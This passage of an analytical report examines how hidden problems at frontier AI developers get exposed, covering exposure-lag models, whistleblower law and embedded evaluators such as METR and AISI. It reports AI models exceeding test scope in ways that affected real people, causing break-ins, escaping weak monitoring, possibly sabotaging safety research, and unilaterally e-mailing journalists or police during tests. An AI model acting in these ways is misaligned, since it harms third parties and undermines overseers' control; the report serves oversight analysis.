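Volkswagen then spent more than 18 months blaming unintentional technical faults. Its engineers admitted the truth to California's regulator on 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued a notice of violation 15 days later. The fraud came to light about nine years after the design work began and more than two years after the road tests. Outsiders needed a long time to prove what the company had done, even though the cars were on public sale and they had the road-test measurements.

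General Motors took even longer to disclose its faulty ignition switch. Gardner Web's *GM to Pay $900 Million to Settle Criminal Probe into Ignition Switch* reports that the company discovered the defect in 2001, a year before production began. Accidents linked to the switch occurred as early as 2005, according to Courthouse News, and GM officials knew by spring 2012 that it had caused deaths. They waited about 20 more months before telling the safety regulator.

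GM made that disclosure itself, but only after an engineer working for the family of a driver killed in one of the cars had found that the company changed the switch without changing its part number.

The lag in the GM case is about 13 years if measured from when the company found the defect, but less than two if measured from when officials knew of the deaths. The longer figure is comparable to other lags measured from the start of a problem. The shorter one is closer to the period of deliberate concealment, and *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* covers only that period, from spring 2012 to about February 2014. Two famous scandals show that a defect can stay hidden for a decade in a product that millions of people use, but they can't show whether that is typical.

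### A constant rate of exposure

A simple model turns a typical lag into the chance that a problem comes out within a given time. It uses a hazard rate, h, which is the rate per year at which problems that are still hidden come to light. If h stays constant, the chance of exposure by time t is

P(exposed by t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

The median lag is the time at which this chance reaches one half, which is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h.

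The median time to exposure for false financial statements is 24 months. If the rate of exposure, h, is constant, the median equals 0.69 / h, so h is about 0.35 a year. The chance of exposure in the first year is then 1 − exp(−0.35), or about 29%. It reaches 50% after two years, 65% after three and 82% after five.

The rates of independent detection channels add. A problem stays hidden only if every channel fails to expose it. For channels with yearly rates h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of that over t years is exp(−h₁t) × exp(−h₂t) × ..., which equals exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + ...)t). For example, two channels that each have a median lag of four years alone have a median lag of two years together. Each channel's share of the exposures equals its share of the total rate. A channel responsible for one sixth of the exposures in the 24-month example would have a rate of about 0.06 a year and a median lag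 of 12 years if it acted alone.

In practice, the channels are not fully independent. An employee may speak only because a journalist has called, and a company that hides evidence well hides it from everyone. Adding the rates therefore tends to overestimate how quickly the best-kept secrets come out.

ACFE's data allow a rough check on whether a constant rate is realistic. The last column of this table shows the model's predictions for a median of 12 months.

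| Time since the fraud began | Share of ACFE's cases detected | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 29% |
| 12 months | 56% | 50% |
| 24 months | 78% | 75% |
| 36 months | 87% | 88% |
| 60 months | 95% | 97% |

The model fits surprisingly well. The real cases include slightly more very short and very long frauds than it predicts, as one would expect if some frauds are easier to find than others. Suppose that half of all cases are exposed at a rate of 1.0 a year and half at a rate of 0.1. After two years, 86% of the easy cases have come out but only 18% of the hard ones. The cases still hidden are mostly hard ones, so the average rate of exposure falls.

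### Why the measured lags are too short

All the lags above come from problems that somebody eventually exposed. A fraud that began five years ago and is still secret has a lag of more than five years, but it appears in none of the data. If only a third of frauds ever come to light, there is no median lag for all frauds, because fewer than half are ever exposed, and a median of 12 or 24 months describes only the exposed ones.

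The bias is particularly strong when the observation period is short. If the true median is 24 months but researchers see only the cases that come out within three years of starting, the median among those cases is about 13.5 months. Frontier AI is a young industry, so any lags measured there so far have this problem.

Another bias is that investigators usually date a fraud from the earliest evidence they can find, so the recorded duration may be too short. ACFE's sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because ACFE asked examiners for their largest recent case, and larger frauds tend to have lasted longer. But ACFE accepted only completed investigations with an identified culprit, which leaves out unsolved cases.

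Several studies used the duration of discovered cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, to estimate an annual rate of 13% to 17%. Many economists took this as the chance that the authorities would catch a cartel in a given year. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us ...*, showed that this was a mistake, because cartels also collapse on their own, often without anyone finding out. The estimated rate measures how quickly cartels end for any reason, so it is an upper limit on the rate of discovery.

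Harrington and Wei also found that discovered cases can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates of how long wrongdoing lasts. Discovered cartels are unusually short-lived if cartels differ mainly in how easy they are to discover, but unusually long-lived if cartels differ mainly in how quickly they collapse, because a cartel that falls apart within months has little time to attract attention. In most of their simulations, the error was below 20% in either direction. However, the lags from detected cases still underestimate how long it would take to expose a problem that does not end by itself.

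Some frauds also end without being exposed, for example when a company has a good year and its real profit covers the false profit it reported earlier. This could reconcile a 24-month median with a detection likelihood of one third. The rate of 0.35 a year would then include all endings, and exposures would account for a third of it, or about 0.12 a year. At that rate, a problem that never ended by itself would take a median of about six years to come out.

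Alternatively, a third of all frauds may be exposed at the full rate of 0.35 while the rest are practically impossible to detect. The chance of exposure within five years is about 44% if the problem persists and exposure is slow, and about 27% if most problems never come out. Both are far below the 82% that the 24-month median seems to imply. These figures are rough because they combine a lag reported by fraud examiners around the world with a detection likelihood for large US companies about 20 years earlier.

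## Employees and former employees

In the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, employees exposed more cases than any other group, mainly because so many of them knew about the fraud. Employees of an AI developer have an even greater advantage over outsiders because they read the transcripts of test runs, work with models the company never releases, and help decide which results go into a system card. In case 4, where the problem stays inside the company, only staff and any outsiders the developer has let in could witness it.

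A researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour may assume that the company will publish it, while the colleague who edits the system card may never hear of the finding. To recognise concealment, somebody has to know both what the company found and what it did not disclose. A few people on a small safety team may know both, but in a company that restricts access to its most sensitive projects, perhaps nobody outside the leadership does.

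### How a concern travels

An employee with a concern can take it to a manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator or the press, and tends to move outward as earlier reports fail. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found this pattern in cases from 1978 to 2020. They drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They used interviews and news reports to record up to 58 facts about each case. Where facts were missing, they give a range that counts every unknown case as a no at the lower end and as a yes at the upper end.

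Half of these whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But in the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of 3 years and a mean of about 7. Much of that time therefore probably passed before the whistleblower noticed anything, or after the first report failed.

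Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor monitoring, but the public learned of the warning only after the models had escaped.

More than 90% of the whistleblowers in the sample were insiders, and roughly 80% of those were executives or mid-level employees. These figures are very weak evidence of how often employees expose wrongdoing, because people usually use "whistleblower" to mean an employee, so lists of famous whistleblowers consist mostly of employees. Dyck and colleagues counted every type of actor and credited employees with only 17% of cases.

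The sample also contains only whistleblowers who succeeded and became well known. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had kept quiet, but they found too little information to publish. Their figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how many employees stay silent or how many reports lead nowhere. Failed reports may well be common, since in at least 40% of the cases the whistleblower had held back because they did not trust that anyone would act.

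Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. In the fraud study, 82% did. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of about half and helped those of 17% to 30%. Both samples leave out people whose reports failed, who may have fared worse because nobody proved them right.

Reporting a problem to a regulator may not make it public, because the regulator may keep the matter confidential or never get to it. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals and gave awards to only 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees had to sift through these submissions. An employee who wants the public to know usually has to go to a journalist, which has the least legal protection.

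### What holds AI staff back

Employees of frontier developers have unusually large sums at stake. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Equity vests over several years, and staff at a private company can often sell it only when the company arranges a sale. An employee may therefore have several years' salary tied up in shares that the employer partly controls.

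Confidentiality terms add a legal risk. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that US law generally lets employers demand broad non-disclosure agreements. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these against genuine whistleblowers, but employees cannot know in advance whether a court will enforce theirs. The US Government Accountability Office reported in March 2026 that such agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

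Trade secret law is stricter about where information may go. Since 2016, a federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover a researcher who gives a journalist an internal test result, or one who tells an official about a serious danger that breaks no law.

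Anonymity is also hard to keep on a small team. If six people saw a test result, an anonymous report about it leaves six suspects, and the company's access logs may narrow the list. Only four of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The AI industry is tight-knit, so a researcher known as a leaker may struggle to find work at the few other companies that train frontier models. Many staff are in the US on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job could force them to leave the country.

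Many of the dangers that worry safety staff come from legal conduct. LawAI gives the example of a developer whose own tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no law by doing so, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who tells the government. The employee may also be unsure how serious the danger is, because the only evidence is a worrying test result that colleagues interpret differently.

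### AI insiders who have spoken

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to choose between their vested equity and a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press reported on the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them.

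Other former employees must have seen these terms before they became news. Their silence suggests that such contracts work, at least for a while.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Lawyers for OpenAI staff also told the SEC that the company's agreements violated securities rules.

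Insiders have kept talking since then, mostly anonymously. For example, they discussed Google DeepMind's publication rules in 2025 and unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting internally to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that other employees will see the case as a warning against raising concerns either way, because almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation.

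These people mostly revealed contracts, company policies, weak safeguards and general fears about powerful models. None of them exposed a specific dangerous behaviour that a developer had found and decided to hide. Developers may have few such secrets, or the secrets may be riskier to leak. Hundreds of people may know about a publication policy, so discussing it anonymously is fairly safe, while leaking a specific test result can reveal who leaked it. The record is therefore good evidence that employees will expose a broken process or a bad contract, but much weaker evidence that they will expose a hidden model behaviour.

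### Protections in force and proposed

The table compares the main laws and bills. All of them protect people from retaliation, and none offers a reward.

| Law or bill | Status | Who it covers | Which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Employees | Violations of any federal, state or local law | Government, or people inside the company |
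| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | In force | Employees in Illinois | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety | Government, or people inside the company |
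| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and since August 2026 also for breaches of the EU's AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | US Senate bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |
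| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in the US House | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, and anything that federal employees may lawfully report, including substantial and specific dangers | Same as the Senate bill |

SB 53, the only law in force in the US that California wrote for frontier developers, gives whistleblowers narrow protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify. Contractors may not qualify, nor may an engineer who discovers a hidden incident while doing other work. The danger must also be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fired OpenAI executive's concerns would probably not have met that threshold.

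Section 1102.5, the older California statute, fills part of this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. A developer that secretly breaks its framework is therefore violating state law, and section 1102.5 should protect any employee in California who reports this to the government. For most staff, SB 53's duties for developers may matter more than its whistleblower clauses. Neither statute covers a danger that is serious but legal and below the catastrophic threshold.

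SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates. This should help when a developer's leaders don't know about a problem, but it will help much less when they are hiding it.

Illinois and New York law protects reports of dangers that don't involve breaking the law, but most of the staff who build frontier models work in California.

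The EU's directive is the only measure in the table that can protect someone who goes to the press. It protects them if earlier reports brought no adequate action within a set time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Karl Koch, one of Gitau's co-authors, helped design it, and their paper describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but European employment law would be of little help if an American employer then fired her.

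The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect American staff the most. A whistleblower who proved retaliation could get their job back, double back pay, and compensation. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away. But whistleblowers would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court only if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days.

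Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to pass the bill, identify several weaknesses in it. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger a model poses, rather than any report of a dangerous model, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It omits violations of state AI laws such as SB 53, does not mention equity, and does not protect people who disclose their concerns publicly. It would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still make everyone sign one. An SEC rule, by contrast, forbids companies even to impose agreements that discourage reports to the regulator.

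Congress has made little progress on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect them in May 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed it in committee in July 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

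In the House, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), with a section on whistleblowers. The following month, Obernolte and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which his office describes as part of the same framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists nine sections, none of which protects whistleblowers. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

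The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Unless the defence bill includes the amendment, supporters of federal protection will have to start again.

### Would rewards work better?

The evidence from health care fraud and the job protections of 2002 suggests that money persuades more employees to speak than protection does. Beri and Baker also favour rewards. Money was among the motives in 27% of their cases, although only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. They add that the SEC, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from a tip, recovered more than $4 billion through its whistleblower programme between 2010 and 2023. But that total does not show how much the SEC would have recovered without paying for tips.

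One objection to paying whistleblowers is that it might weaken their moral motive, which at least 87% of those in the sample seemed to have. Beri and Baker report that experiments on this question conflict. The 87% figure is also less informative than it looks, because the sample includes only people who spoke up. Some colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same principles but been less able to afford losing their jobs.

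Rewards could also attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if the agency can recognise them, although the SEC's backlog shows that sorting tips takes a lot of staff.

A more serious problem is that these rewards are a share of a penalty, so an employee gets no reward for reporting a dangerous tendency that a developer hid without breaking a law. Even when the developer does break the law, the penalty may be small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so the largest fine would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000 on the SEC's scale. That is less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year, and far less than the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could produce a reward of $3 million to $9 million if Congress added a reward programme.

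Protection has a similar weakness, because it may not replace what a whistleblower loses. If a court counted only cash salary, double back pay under the Senate bill would give the median Anthropic engineer roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, about as much as the engineer would have earned in salary and equity combined. But it would not make up for unvested shares granted in earlier years, and courts have not settled whether whistleblowers can recover those.

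Rewards for whistleblowers are probably the better tool for exposing violations of the law, including violations of reporting duties, provided the fines are large. If a danger is still legal, a law must protect its disclosure before rewards can make any difference.

The SEC's whistleblower programme covers securities violations, so it could already pay an employee who proved that an AI developer had misled its investors about safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report this kind of fraud. However, these laws protect investors, and a company can hide a dangerous model from the public without deceiving its investors.

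### Fewer human witnesses

As developers automate more of their research, fewer people will see each problem.

The hazard-rate model shows how much the number of witnesses could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees know about a problem and together would expose it at a rate of 0.06 a year, which gives a median lag of about 12 years if nobody else speaks. If each acts independently, the rate per person is 0.003 a year. With only five witnesses, the total rate falls to 0.015 a year and the median lag rises to about 46 years. The rate could fall further than this because people find it easier to speak when a colleague agrees with them.

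Automation can also make concealed problems easier to find, because AI agents leave written records of most of what they do. An employee with access to those records and a model to search them could find evidence that once took a whole team to collect. But the records help only if somebody has a reason to read them, and Anthropic did not search its own records for break-ins until OpenAI disclosed one.

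AI systems could in principle replace the missing witnesses by reporting misconduct themselves. A model that reads every log might detect a skipped safety test that no human saw, and it would not risk losing equity or a visa by reporting it. Some models have already done something similar in tests. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes how the model, when given the necessary tools and instructions to act boldly, sometimes e-mailed journalists or law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing by its users.

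Anthropic accepts, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders. For now, though, it tells Claude to treat unauthorised reporting as essentially ruled out, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no system for handling such reports.

The worry about judgement is reasonable, because developers constantly test models with invented crimes and the models often cannot tell a test from reality. Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation, and a model that made the opposite mistake could report a fictional fraud to the police. If many copies made that mistake, regulators could receive thousands of false reports, which would make the genuine ones harder to find. Much safety research also tries to prevent models from acting against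 their developers' instructions, even for good reasons.

A more practical version would let models report certain things to a named recipient. For example, a developer could tell the models that run its experiments to alert the board or an outside evaluator whenever a team skips a required test. But leaders who wanted to hide a problem could change the models' training, their instructions or the recipient of the alerts. The system would therefore be more useful for problems that leaders have not noticed than for those they have decided to conceal.

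## Outside evaluators given access by the developer

Frontier developers increasingly show some of their internal evidence to outside evaluators, mostly small research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also test models. Evaluators risk less than employees do by speaking out, because publishing findings is their job and they have no unvested shares to lose. But the developer decides whether to give them access and what to show them, and it often has a say in what they publish.

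### What evaluators see

Until recently, outside evaluators often got access only to a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover all internal use, or how staff respond to a warning. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from any test.

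Documents and interviews fill part of this gap. For a 2025 review, METR received the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, along with an internal team's critique of it. Anthropic also answered written questions and made key employees available for interviews. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the four companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

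After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026), six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 also reports that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

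Anthropic does not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of its models' architecture with the METR team, though it may approve exceptions for architecture. The legal exclusion could matter more than it seems, because companies usually call in lawyers once an incident looks serious.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each working within an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

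| Evaluator | Size of the effort | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Most internal information, including training and safeguards | Its own analysis, minus information in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, in training, tests and internal use | Its own analysis, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
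| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Its own analysis, on the same terms |
| AISI testing Claude Mythos 5 | 43 test runs | The model, without its usual cybersecurity safeguards | It published its own incident report |

The METR team at Anthropic could come across a case 4 problem, such as the accidental training on Claude's chain of thought. Apollo Research could too, if the problem fell within its scope. Transluce probably could not, because its task is to assess OpenAI's tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI an initial exercise. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, so most problems would arise when Transluce's staff were not there.

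Even with unlimited access, evaluators would have far more records than they could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, or about 80 million for each of the six METR staff. Evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches, and Anthropic's first automated search missed one of its four break-ins.

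Anthropic found that fourth break-in while assembling transcripts to share with METR. METR had not discovered anything, but having to hand over the records made Anthropic look at them again. An evaluator can therefore bring a problem to light just by asking for the evidence, at least when the company has not noticed the problem and is willing to report it.

### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic gives its evaluators different rights depending on how much they see. Evaluators with the narrowest access see only what Anthropic selects for a particular question, and they need its approval to publish. Those with wider access, including the six METR staff, can publish without approval. Anthropic can still make them remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what belongs in those categories. According to 春夏冬, the evaluators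 may say publicly how much access they had and whether they think the cuts were justified.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Apollo considers this right essential. Without it, readers could not distinguish an evaluator that had looked everywhere and found nothing from one that had seen very little.

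Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. METR works with several competing companies, so a leak from its staff or computers could help a rival. Anthropic therefore requires the six METR staff to keep their work separate from the rest of METR. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they got no sensitive information.

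### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on the August report. The reviewers say that their review was relatively lightweight and that they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

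The section concerned misalignment, here meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It considered it very unlikely that a model had severe hidden misalignment that pervaded its behaviour, and expected little harm from misalignment that appeared only in certain situations. It also expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the possible damage. Anthropic therefore concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July 2026.

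METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR is right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. One problem was a benchmark for covert abilities, which METR thought was a poor measure of whether a model could escape the company's internal monitoring. Another was that recent incidents included the kind of situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely.

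To see why this doubt matters, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a report like Anthropic's would find "low risk" in 95% of the cases where the risk is low. If it would wrongly find "low risk" in only 10% of high-risk cases, that finding should lower the reader's estimate to about 3%. If it would do so in 60% of them, the estimate should fall only to about 14%.

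METR read a version of the report that included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. They showed worrying behaviour by models and how the monitoring had responded. These examples led METR to conclude that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. METR urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items. It also recommended that Anthropic have people attack the whole monitoring system to find its gaps, and consider whether models could distort the company's safety decisions.

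The public therefore learned that worrying examples existed, but not what they were. This only partly exposes a hidden model behaviour, though it gives journalists, regulators and investors a specific question to ask. Jurkovic and colleagues could compare Anthropic's internal report with what the company had published, but they had no way to discover an incident that Anthropic had left out of the internal report.

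### More access, more redaction

METR had much more access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

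This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

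On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in the public and private versions of its risk report about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was doing so, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor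 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This is about as close as an embedded evaluator has come to exposing something a developer had kept from the public, and it took about three months. The case is mild because the public wording was defensible and faster research is not in itself harmful. But someone who read only the public report would not have known how close Anthropic thought it might be to the threshold.

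### The incident that UK testers disclosed

On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved in one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

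AISI observed the behaviour in its own test runs, so it did not need Anthropic's help to get the evidence. The small number of runs may also have helped, since a team can examine 43 transcripts far more closely than the 141,006 that Anthropic had to search for its own incidents. AISI published the report even though its own practice of leaving internet access on, which it has since changed, had contributed to the incident.

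The UK incident also affects how to interpret Anthropic's earlier incidents. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company had blamed those on a misconfiguration, including to Congress, and has since withdrawn that explanation. Nobody had connected AISI's test to the internet by mistake, so misconfiguration cannot explain what the model did there.

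A government tester has no commercial reason to keep quiet, and its own tests can reveal a dangerous tendency that the developer has missed or played down. The tester is therefore useful in case 1, and in case 2 if the developer hands over the unreleased model. It is much less useful in case 4, because testing a model does not reveal a security breach or a skipped safety check.

### How evaluators differ from auditors

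Like AI evaluators, financial auditors examine a company from inside and publish an opinion, but they were the first to expose only about a tenth of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. AI evaluators have some of the same weaknesses.

The law requires a listed US company to have an auditor, and the company's independent directors choose it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded assessors and admitted them voluntarily. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Bank supervisors also report mainly to the regulator and keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR reports to the public.

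Unlike a company's auditors, METR took no money from Anthropic for the research assessment, only free use of its models. Other evaluators are less financially independent. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or the government. Neither kind of funding exists yet for this purpose.

METR is more financially independent than an ordinary auditor, but Gyges thinks it would still fail the independence rules for accountants because its staff have personal ties to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties of this kind, and that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI developers. The objection is reasonable, though nobody has shown that such ties changed METR's findings.

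Half of the auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year. This has not happened to METR so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to show much about the risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

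But in the May review and in both later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that found its models too dangerous to use. A developer could also penalize an evaluator almost invisibly, by not renewing a pilot.

The clearest difference is the legal duty to report. Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and senior management fails to deal with it, the auditor must report to the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC, even if it resigns.

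The embedded assessors work under private contracts that give them a right to publish but no legal duty to do so. An evaluator that wants to keep its access can therefore stay silent about a borderline finding without breaking any rule.

Auditors also have agreed accounting standards to apply. Cotra thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI developers. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, for instance, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Evaluators often have to argue that the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, which is harder to turn into a headline than an accountant's finding that a company booked a sale that never happened. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief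 of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Independent verification by law

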